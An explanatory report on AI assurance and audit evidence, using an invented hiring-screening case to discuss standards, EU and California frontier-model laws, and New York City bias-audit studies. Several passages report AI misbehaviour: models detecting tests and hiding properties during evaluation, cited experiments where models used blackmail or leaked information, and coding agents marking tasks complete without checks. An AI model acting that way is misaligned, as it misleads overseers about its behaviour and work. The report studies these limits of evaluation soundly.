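# Assurance and auditability of AI systems: what evidence of compliance can and cannot show

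## What assurance, auditability and verifiability mean

AI assurance is the work of checking what an organisation claims about an AI system and telling other people how far they can rely on the claim. The term comes from accountancy, where auditors examine a company's accounts for investors who cannot do so themselves. According to CISAC's *Mind the Gap*, an essay from a security research centre at Stanford University, governments now rely to some extent on assessments, audits and certification to govern AI, whether or not they plan AI regulations. Auditability is whether an outsider could examine a system, and verifiability is whether an outsider could check a particular claim without taking anyone's word for it. An organisation can have one of the three without another.

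### A rejected job applicant

In an invented case, an employer gets more job applications than its staff can read, so it uses a screening tool that scores each application and rejects the low scorers. A software firm sells the tool, which contains a language model trained by another company, usually called the developer. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A cloud company supplies the machines that everything runs on. The tool rejects one applicant, who complains nine months later that it treated her unfairly.

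None of the four organizations involved can reconstruct the decision alone. The employer knows what it told its recruiters to do with the scores. The software firm knows, or should know, which version of the tool was live that week. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, and the cloud company knows which software ran on which machine.

The hiring setting is realistic enough. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* warns of unfair bias or discrimination at every stage of hiring, including screening, and a minister was still referring to that guidance in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Recruitment*, 2026). *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also lists hiring systems among the high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act.

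### Claims, criteria, evidence and records

The applicant thinks the tool was unfair and the employer thinks it was fair. An examiner cannot settle the dispute because neither side has said what would count as unfair. The examiner needs a claim, meaning a statement about a system or an organisation that evidence could support or refute. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood evidence and arguments can raise or lower. Its examples of claims that AI developers make range from keeping to stated data-usage protocols to acting in line with society's interests. An auditor could test the claim about data usage against logs, but it is hard to imagine a finding that would refute the claim about society's interests.

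A criterion is the rule, standard or promise against which an examiner judges a claim. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards organisations publish for testing, inspection and certification, uses the term "specified requirement", meaning any need or expectation that someone has stated. The choice of criterion can decide the result. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), gives the example of customer satisfaction. One assessor might count complaints that the company resolved, another might count repeat purchases, and they would get different answers about the same company. The screening tool might likewise meet one criterion by passing similar shares of men and women, but fail another by wrongly rejecting many more qualified women than qualified men.

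Evidence is the information an examiner uses to reach a conclusion. The IAASB distinguishes the quantity of evidence ("sufficiency") from its quality ("appropriateness"), and more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. A record is any artefact kept as evidence, such as a document, a log, a frozen model version, a test result or a signed approval. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was created, and coverage to the extent that it describes what happened. A log that lists every score but omits the model version may have perfect integrity but poor coverage.

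Something also has to connect the evidence to the claim. Brundage and colleagues borrow a safety engineering framework, used in the nuclear, aviation and defence industries, that calls this connection the argument. For example, the claim might be that the version of the tool that scored the applicant is the one the software firm had tested for bias. The evidence is a log entry and a test report that show the same version number. The argument is that the same number means the same software. If engineers at the firm can change the tool's settings without changing the number, the argument fails, even though both records are genuine.

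### What counts as assurance

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim. Someone who relies on the claim gains that confidence after an examiner has assessed the evidence. The sources broadly share this idea but disagree about nearly everything else about assurance.

Accountants have the tightest definition of assurance. For IAASB, a practitioner in an assurance engagement gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of intended users "other than the responsible party". An engagement therefore always has at least three roles: someone answers for the subject matter, someone else examines it, and others rely on the result. The opinion is the examiner's stated conclusion, including its scope, confidence and limits. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that ISAE 3000 stays in use for assurance outside financial and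 sustainability reporting, so it is the natural standard for an accountancy firm that examines a screening tool.

British officials use the word more broadly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, with the aim of "justified trust". Under the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), developers and deployers can carry out assurance themselves. The software firm's own bias test would therefore count as assurance in British usage but not under ISAE 3000, because nobody separate from the firm has examined anything.

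ISO/IEC has no separate entry for "assurance" among its terms for assessment and attestation. The word appears in a note on "attestation", which means issuing a statement that an object has met its requirements. There, assurance is what the statement conveys to its readers, and it is not in itself a legal guarantee. In the introduction to the 2004 edition of these terms, ISO/IEC explained that "attestation" was replacing the older phrase "assurance of conformity".

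*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assurance from audit. It holds that an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for failures, whereas assurance also covers the processes behind those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and helps people improve it. Kim and colleagues say they chose the word "assurance" partly because "audit" sounds punitive to many people. The standards bodies don't separate the two this way. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an audit can examine a process or a management system as well as a product. IAASB treats the audit of financial accounts as one kind of assurance, and it doesn't count consulting as assurance. An examiner who spent months helping the software firm repair its tool would, in accountants' terms, be drifting into consulting, and would later have to judge work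 they had shaped.

The UK government counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* reports that organisations in Britain can mean different things by the same assurance term, so an employer that orders "assurance" of its screening tool could receive a bias test, a review of its policies or a formal opinion. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". In its roadmap the following year, the government acknowledged that technical standards for AI systems, and for the people assuring them, were still developing, so by the department's test a good part of what this market sells is probably advice.

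### Auditability and verifiability

A system and the organisation around it are auditable if an independent party can examine them against criteria. For Verma and colleagues, this depends on whether auditors can find, reach and trace the data, decisions and processes they need. They distinguish auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is whether people can follow how the system reaches its outputs. The tool can be auditable even if nobody can explain why the model gave the applicant 41 out of 100 (an invented score), provided the software firm kept her application, the settings and the model version so that an auditor can repeat the scoring.

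The separation is not complete, and Verma and colleagues also count the opacity of large models among the serious barriers to auditing. Rerunning the tool can show whether it scores the same application differently under a different name, but not why. Verma and colleagues also quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who calls auditing "an active process of making things auditable". On that view, the software firm cannot make its tool auditable on its own, because it has to work out with its examiners what to log and what will count as an adequate log.

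A claim is verifiable if another party can check it without taking the claimant's word. Brundage and colleagues treat verifiability as a matter of degree and distinguish it from formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof that a technical claim is true. They also accept that some important claims cannot be verified.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines verification more strictly, as "confirmation of truthfulness". When applied to claims, it concerns events that have already occurred or results already obtained. Claims about a future use call for validation, defined as "confirmation of plausibility". Most of the sample claims that Brundage and colleagues list begin with "we will", so nobody could verify them yet under these definitions. The applicant's case concerns a score from nine months ago, so it falls under verification by either definition.

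### How the three come apart

Suppose the software firm kept everything from the week of the rejection in good order, but nobody has ever examined it. The tool is auditable, but there is no assurance yet because no one has compared the records with a criterion. The applicant has no more reason than before to believe that the tool treated her fairly.

Suppose instead that an auditor reads the developer's confidential test records and concludes that the tool met the agreed criterion. The applicant sees only the auditor's opinion. If the auditor is competent and independent, the opinion gives the applicant some assurance, but she cannot check it and has to trust the auditor instead of the employer. The IAASB rules partly address this problem. The auditor must summarise the work behind the conclusion in the report, and must keep a file from which an experienced practitioner with no previous connection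 to the job could understand the procedures, the evidence and the main judgements. A second auditor with that file could review the opinion but the applicant still could not, so a claim may be verifiable by one party and not by another.

The cloud company provides a hardware attestation, which is a statement, digitally signed by a chip, about which software the chip is running. (In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, "attestation" means something different, which a person or an organisation issues.) Anyone with the right key can confirm that the signature is valid. The claim that this chip ran this software is verifiable, but it has no bearing on the applicant's score because the chip is in a machine that handled the employer's payroll.

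### Limited and reasonable assurance

Opinions also differ in how much work supports them. The IAASB recognises two levels, reasonable and limited, and defines both by engagement risk, the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. This risk has up to three components, of which the auditor directly influences only the last: the information may be prone to error, the organisation's controls may miss an error, and the auditor's procedures may miss it too.

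For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and words the conclusion positively, saying that the information accords with the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work, and words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to the auditor's attention that suggests a material misstatement.

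Suppose the tool scored 12,000 applications in the quarter when it rejected the applicant (the figures in this example are invented). An auditor seeking reasonable assurance might rerun 400 of them, test whether staff could change the settings without approval, and ask the cloud company to confirm which version was running. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the engineers, compare the quarter's pass rate with the previous quarter's, and rerun 25 applications.

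A limited assurance report must state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. Readers cannot easily tell how much lower, because the IAASB lets limited assurance range from just above a barely meaningful level to just below reasonable assurance, and does not expect auditors to put a number on it. The summary of procedures is therefore often the most informative part of the report. Reasonable assurance is not certainty either, because auditors work from samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A criterion that is unsuitable at one level is also unsuitable at the other, however much work the auditor does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a separate scale, AI Assurance Levels, for audits of the leading AI companies.

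### Who examines, and what they examine

ISO/IEC classifies reviews by the reviewer's relation to the thing under review. If a software firm tests its own hiring tool, that is first-party review, even if the firm brings in a consultant who works under its control. Second-party review comes from someone with a user's interest, such as an employer checking the tool before buying it. Regulators and consumer groups also count as second parties. Third-party review comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The labels depend on what is being reviewed, so if the question is whether the employer's hiring process is sound, the employer's own check is first-party.

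A third-party auditor belongs neither to the organisation being audited nor to those who rely on the result. Kim and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that the auditor be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this could include the software firm's internal audit department. The strict definition is safer for the applicant since, as Verma and colleagues report, outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

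An audit of procedures examines how an organisation governs its work, including who approves a new version, whether recruiters review rejections and whether anyone follows the written policy, while a model test examines how the system behaves. The British guidance includes both, with a "compliance audit" of adherence to policies and rules and a "bias audit" of a system's inputs and outputs. If the employer's policy requires a recruiter to review every rejection, all the signed reviews may be on file even though the tool marks down everyone with a gap in their career. A tool may also pass every bias test but be used in an office where recruiters never open the applications it rejects.

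Kim and colleagues argue for doing both because each gives an incomplete signal about quality. They tried their combined method on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They assume, as is common, that good process shapes good outcomes, but do not claim to have shown it, so a clean audit of procedures remains weak evidence about any particular score.

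How much a model test can find depends on the examiner's access. An examiner with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as settings or intermediate scores, and white-box access adds all of them, including the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Assurance firms have told the UK government that they often cannot get the information they need, in part because clients worry about commercial confidentiality. The audit gap is the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule calls for and the access independent examiners have.

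## Turning a rule into a claim that can be checked

A law or a contract usually states a duty, which an auditor cannot test until it is broken down into claims. For example, the employer's hiring policy might say, "We screen applicants fairly and never penalise career breaks. Outsiders test our tool for bias every year, and a recruiter reviews every rejection." The auditor notes who made the promise and which dates it covers, then splits it until each claim could be true even if the others were false. Beside each claim, the auditor writes the finding that would refute it. This should happen before anyone opens the records, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever they show as good enough.

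The promise "We screen applicants fairly" needs a criterion, such as how often women pass compared with men, before anyone can check it. It can then be turned into four kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Claim in the applicant's case | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | On the day of the rejection, the employer held an outside bias report less than a year old | The newest report was 14 months old |
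| People followed a procedure | A recruiter read the application before the rejection went out | The access log shows that nobody opened the file |
| A system has a property | The tool passes women at no less than 80% of the rate for men | A rerun of the quarter's applications gives 65% |
| A system lacks a property | The tool never marks anyone down for a career break | Two applications that differ only in the break get different scores |

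Claims that a document exists are the easiest to check and usually the least informative for the applicant. An examiner can find a report and read its date in minutes, but the test behind it may have been poor. To check a claim about procedure, the examiner needs records that people made as they worked, and has to distinguish each step from the record of it. If one recruiter signed 60 reviews in four minutes (an invented example), the reviews almost certainly did not happen, even though the signatures are genuine.

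A claim that a system has a property must specify a measure, a threshold and a population before anyone can check it. For example, a hiring tool might pass women at 85% of the men's rate across all jobs but at 60% of the men's rate for warehouse jobs, so the claim has to specify which jobs it covers.

Claims that a system lacks a property are easier to refute than to prove. One mismatched pair of applications refutes the claim about career breaks, but no number of matching pairs proves it, because the next pair might differ. The same is true of claims that a model cannot do something, which a single success refutes.

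Some ordinary-looking duties are also absence claims. "A recruiter reviews every rejection" means that no rejection went out unreviewed. An examiner can check this for a given quarter by going through all the rejections, since their number is finite, provided the list is complete. The claim about career breaks can't be checked this way because it covers every application that anyone might ever send.

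### Article 55 and SB 53

Two laws on the most capable AI models contain all four kinds of claim. Either could bind the developer of the model used in the screening tool, though neither would settle the applicant's complaint.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

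The testing duty becomes claims about procedure and documents, which an auditor could refute by finding that nobody ran the tests or wrote them up. "Adequately secure" is a claim about a property, but it has no threshold. The reporting duty includes an absence claim, that the provider had no serious incident it failed to report. The duty to mitigate is the hardest to turn into a checkable claim. If a provider writes that its model poses no unacceptable risk of escaping human control, that is also an absence claim, and proof that the provider ran the required tests does not establish it.

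California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) says that the law accepts self-attested reports and incident disclosures as evidence, with no outside audit before launch. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required an outside determination of safety, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

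Under SB 53, an outsider can easily check whether a developer has a framework and, with enough access, whether staff followed it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that writes "our model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" has volunteered a claim that a capability is absent, which someone may later refute. A refutation alone would not prove a breach, because the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

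### What a clean test record can rule out

Developers often support absence claims with tests that found no failures. Let p be the share of uses in which a system fails. If the tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean tests, a tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p. The answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

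The 95% confidence level describes the method. If the true rate were above 0.1%, all 3,000 tests would be clean less than 5% of the time.

A failure rate of 0.1% still permits 1,000 failures in a million uses. That may be tolerable in a tool that misreads dates, but not in a model that gives out working instructions for a weapon. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The bound also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If, hypothetically, only 30 of the 3,000 test applications came from people over 60, the lack of failures would show only that the failure rate for that group is below a bound of just under 10%.

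The tests bound how often the system fails in tests. That bound applies to real use only if the tests are "representative", meaning that the system behaves the same way in both. This condition can fail for mundane reasons. For example, the software firm may have tested version 5 while the employer was still running version 4.

Test results can also mislead when a model behaves differently because it detects a test. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. A clean record therefore gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other, whether it covers 3,000 tests or three million. The concern is plausible. They cite experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models from several leading developers used blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in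 which models distinguished test settings from real ones.

An examiner can partly avoid this problem by mixing tests into ordinary traffic, so that the system cannot tell them apart. This is fairly easy for the screening tool, because the examiner can add real applications from last quarter to the normal queue. It is much harder for rare and dangerous behaviour, because nobody wants to give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe to see whether it does.

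### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion. A fragile claim may well be true, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that people treat such claims as better supported than they are, especially claims that a model has no hidden objectives and will not deceive its users or escape their control.

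The audit gap is measured by comparing two levels of access for each law or standard. A is the level that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes, and V is the level that independent examiners can get. The scale has five levels: querying the model, reading its documentation, grey-box access, white-box access, and examination by a state with legal powers to demand what it wants. A law or standard is green if V reaches A, which means there is no audit gap. It is amber if V falls short but a controlled-access arrangement could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that examiners do not have at scale.

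To set V, they took the highest level that four outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements with developers in 2024 and 2025. The four are the UK AI Security Institute and the research groups METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. To set A, they asked four questions of each instrument:

- What does it literally require?
- What would have to be true of the model for that requirement to be satisfiable?
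- What evidence does it accept?
- What access does that evidence assume?

They coded 21 instruments this way, four of them only for comparison. Three were red, including SB 53, and 16 were amber, including Article 55. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a governance questionnaire, was partly green. A United Nations resolution received no colour.

Most of the judgement lies in deciding what would have to be true of the model for the developer to comply. Seth and Sankarapu read SB 53 as requiring developers to be able to characterise such things as the absence of early signs of loss of control. A narrower reader could take it to require only that developers honestly publish whatever assessment they made, which is a claim about documents and procedure rather than the model.

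The colours seem to depend more on this reading than on the formula. SB 53 and Article 55 have the same access code, queries plus documentation, yet SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. On the formula alone, SB 53 should arguably be green, since outside evaluators can already get roughly that much access. Seth and Sankarapu mark it red because they think queries and documents could never verify the underlying claim. That worry is reasonable, but it is about the access needed to verify the claim, whereas they define A as the access that the accepted evidence assumes.

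They acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, and they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text. In their sensitivity test, they recolour five contestable amber rows and the main finding holds, but they do not vary their reading of what the laws require. An appendix also counts four red rows where the table has three, apparently because it lists SB 1047 twice.

Both authors work for Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company, and they propose adding tests of model internals to the access that developers already grant voluntarily. Their employer's interest is a reason for some caution about the colours, but it doesn't affect the argument about absence claims, which readers can check for themselves.

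One could object that most claims are not like this, and Seth and Sankarapu largely agree. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for what they call decomposable claims, such as bias within a stated limit, robustness to specified inputs, or the presence of a capability. They praise AI Verify for keeping mainly to claims that such tests can support.

Some defenders of behavioural testing go further and argue that good tests, set out in a structured safety argument, give regulators probabilities to act on, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers in those industries understand much better how their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products will meet. They seem to be right about hidden objectives, but the rejected applicant's dispute is about pass rates, career breaks and whether a recruiter opened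 her file. An examiner could resolve much of this with ordinary tests and logs.

Developers can also claim that a model's safeguards would contain the harm if the model had harmful aims, instead of claiming that it has none. This is a claim that the system has a property, and testers can check it by attacking the safeguards directly. Seth and Sankarapu object that some laws require evidence of something else. They are right, although legislators could decide to require evidence about the safeguards instead.

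### New York City's hiring law

Even a claim that is easy to check may go unchecked. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about that audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

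The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate. If 50% of men and 40% of women pass, the ratio for women is 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It requires a document and some procedures but does not require the tool to have any particular property, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

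For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the documents in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted a report. The sample drew heavily on employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

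Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, and two employers with identical software can reach different answers. In the invented case, the employer might argue that the law doesn't cover its tool because its recruiters' reviews count for more than the score.

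An employer with no visible report may therefore have no such tool, have decided that its tool is exempt, be unaware of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere obscure, or paid for an audit and kept the result private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The term describes what the public knows about an employer, rather than a third status alongside compliance and non-compliance. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

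The claim "this employer broke the law" requires at least two findings: that the employer used a covered tool, and that it failed to get or publish an audit. A missing report is evidence only for the second. Researchers can count the employers that visibly complied, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

The reports that employers publish may overrepresent favorable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market do worse than that, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial motive to withhold low ratios, because a published one could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per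 violation per day.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. But an audit may contain little or no data from the employer that posted it, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. Auditors may also use test data when real data is scarce, and in some audits a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Such an audit provides no evidence about the tool, even though it satisfies the claim that a document exists.

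Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios. As an invented example of their method, suppose 100 of 200 men pass and 80 of 200 women pass, a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's pass rate would be 80 out of 250 and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If they all passed, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the least favourable assumption. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is extreme, and the share falls to 28% if the missing applicants had the same make-up as the rest.

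In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

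The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The 17 potential problems are therefore all in published reports, and the comparison provides no evidence about employers that posted none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these audits, report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it gets so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints. A regulator that relies on complaints made through a hotline that loses most of them would see little evidence of non-compliance whether or not employers were complying.

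That may be changing. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert to clients, the law firm WilmerHale describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division at the department, and expects more aggressive investigations, including into algorithmic decisions. The department's commissioner has subpoena power, so the department could demand internal documents to check whether a particular employer used a covered tool, which the students could not do.

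Newer state laws involve different kinds of claim. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating since January 2026. A rejected applicant cares about whether the AI had that effect, but someone still has to produce the evidence. From October 2027, Connecticut will require written notices to applicants but not a bias audit, although courts may consider evidence of bias testing. It will be easy to check whether a Connecticut employer sent the notice, but the applicant won't learn from it whether the tool was fair.

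### Organisations that adapt to the audit

A preference for what is easy to check can change the organisations being audited. Michael Power, the accounting scholar who described auditing as making things auditable, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems and paperwork instead of the work itself, and that organisations rearrange themselves accordingly. Some set up a compliance office that satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff start to pursue whatever the auditor counts. Verma and colleagues quote Pentland, another scholar of auditing, on turning things into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with", which does not necessarily improve them.

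At the employer, for example, managers might respond to the complaint by buying software that records a click for every reviewed rejection. Recruiters could then click without reviewing the application, and the next auditor would find a complete record of reviews that may not have happened.

Local Law 144 offers some real examples, though they mostly involve employers adapting to the limits of what the law covers. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Seth and Sankarapu describe a similar pattern in the regulation of advanced models, where commercial speed, national competition and convenience favour superficial tests, and later rules tend to copy earlier ones in what they accept as evidence. They present this as a reason to expect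 the audit gap to persist, but do not claim to have proved the cause.

One good objection to Power's argument is that it is hard to test, since a change confined to the compliance office and a change throughout the organisation would both support it. Another is that rule-makers wanted some of this reshaping. If the software firm starts recording which model version produced each score because auditors keep asking, it has reorganised itself around the audit, and the applicant is better off.

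New York's experience is also evidence that audits are more than ritual, since other people found the random scores, the missing data and the 17 potential problems by checking the audits.

When employers adapt to an audit, the harm probably depends on which claim the auditor tests. An employer that knows the auditor will look for a signed form has a reason to produce signed forms. If the auditor instead reruns last quarter's real applications with the career breaks removed, the easiest way to pass is to use a tool that ignores career breaks.

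## Keeping records that outlast the deployed system

To test a claim about the applicant's rejection, an examiner has to establish what the tool was doing nine months ago. The software firm has probably updated it several times since, and the developer may have replaced the model inside it. The examiner therefore has to rely on whatever records people made at the time and kept.

### Records of the system itself

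Technical documentation records what a system is for, how its builders designed it and how they tested it. The software firm writes it for the screening tool, relying partly on what the developer tells it about the model. Years later, an examiner can use it to establish what the firm intended and which risks it knew about. If the firm listed career breaks as a likely source of error, for example, it cannot easily claim that nobody foresaw the problem. The documentation stays useful for as long as people may dispute the design, but it does not show what the tool did with a particular application.

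A training-data manifest lists the datasets used to train a model, with their sources, versions and filtering. The developer makes one, and the software firm makes another if it trained the model further on past hiring decisions. The second manifest might reveal that those decisions came from a company that hired few women. A manifest is worth keeping while any model trained on the data is in use, though it cannot show what the model learned.

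Records also have to be detailed enough to check claims about the system. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a format for recording what an AI system's answer is based on, and they describe a gap in their own records. They had kept the procedure for dividing their data into training and test sets, but no verified list of which examples went into each, so they could not establish that the test examples were new to their system.

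Frozen weights and configurations are saved copies of the model and of everything else that shapes its output, such as the software firm's instructions to the model and the employer's pass mark. Usually the developer holds the weights and the software firm holds the rest. An examiner needs these copies to run new tests on the old system, such as rescoring the application without its career break. They stay useful as long as someone has the hardware and software to run them. By themselves, they do not show which version was live on a given day or what inputs it received.

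The saved parts of a system have to come from the same date. An examiner who combined March's weights with June's instructions would be testing a system that nobody had used. Morgan (2026) proposes storing the model version, dataset identifiers, settings and policies under one version number. Morgan has not tested the proposal, but software engineers already manage large systems in much the same way.

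### Records of tests and approvals

A test transcript, made by whoever runs the test, contains every input and output, whereas a test report may give only the score. The transcript is worth keeping for as long as anyone relies on the result, mainly because it lets someone else score the test again. It cannot show how the system behaves in cases that nobody tried.

When Ozturk and Aydiner enlarged a model from about 252 million to 642 million parameters, its share of correct answers rose from 8.0% to 8.8%. They then discovered that their scoring program could count a short number as correct when it merely occurred inside a longer one. Because they had not kept the original answers, they could not rescore them, and they no longer present the gain as evidence. In another experiment, they had only a rounded accuracy figure left (0.9133 over 150 examples). They could work out from it that the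 system got 137 right, but they no longer had the individual predictions.

Approvals and exceptions record who authorised a step and who waived one. The software firm makes them when it releases a version, and the employer makes them when it adopts the tool or overrides a score. They can show who was responsible, which people often dispute years later, but not that the person who signed understood what they were signing. Exceptions tend to be more informative. A note allowing version 5 to go live before its bias test had finished would matter more to the applicant than a dozen routine approvals.

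*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, how problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### Operating logs and incident reports

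An operating log is the record that a system generates automatically as it runs. In the applicant's case, it might contain the time, an application number, the model version, the score and what happened next. The employer, the software firm or the cloud company may hold it. The log cannot explain the score, but no other record can connect the applicant to a particular score from a particular version, so it stays useful for as long as she or anyone else can still complain.

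A log can also record an attempt as if it had succeeded. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied the logs of 45 work sessions by AI agents that write software. Of 3,548 file changes that the agents requested, 40 never took effect, and an observer who logged only the requests would have counted them as done. The agents also marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, 186 of them with no check between the edit and the mark. The employer's log could have the same weakness, although hiring tools are very different from coding agents. An entry reading "sent for human review" may mean only that the software put the file in a queue.

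For systems that look things up before answering, Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, suggests that the record of each search include at least the query, who or what made it, whether the system allowed access and why, and the identifier and version of each source. The paper presents a design and reports no trial of it. If a manager has rewritten a job description since the screening tool compared the applicant with it, an examiner who has only the file name would find the wrong text.

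An incident report records what went wrong, when someone noticed and what they did about it. The organisation that discovers the problem usually writes the report, which covers only what somebody noticed and chose to call an incident. It can show that the employer knew of a fault and kept using the tool, and it becomes more useful as later reports reveal a pattern.

### Retention under the EU AI Act

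The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to anyone, although the case assumes that they apply to the software firm and the employer. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the uses whose duties the EU has postponed. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Lawmakers blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

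The amendment also leaves out many older systems. If a company put a high-risk system on the market before the starting date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The applicant's case therefore also assumes that the software firm launched or significantly redesigned its tool after 2 December 2027. If the firm had sold the same tool unchanged since 2026, the retention periods below would not apply to it.

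*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime, including of events relevant to spotting risks, substantial modifications and problems in operation. It names specific fields, such as start and end times, only for certain biometric systems. It does not mention version numbers, though an auditor could argue that nobody can spot a modification in a hiring tool's log without them.

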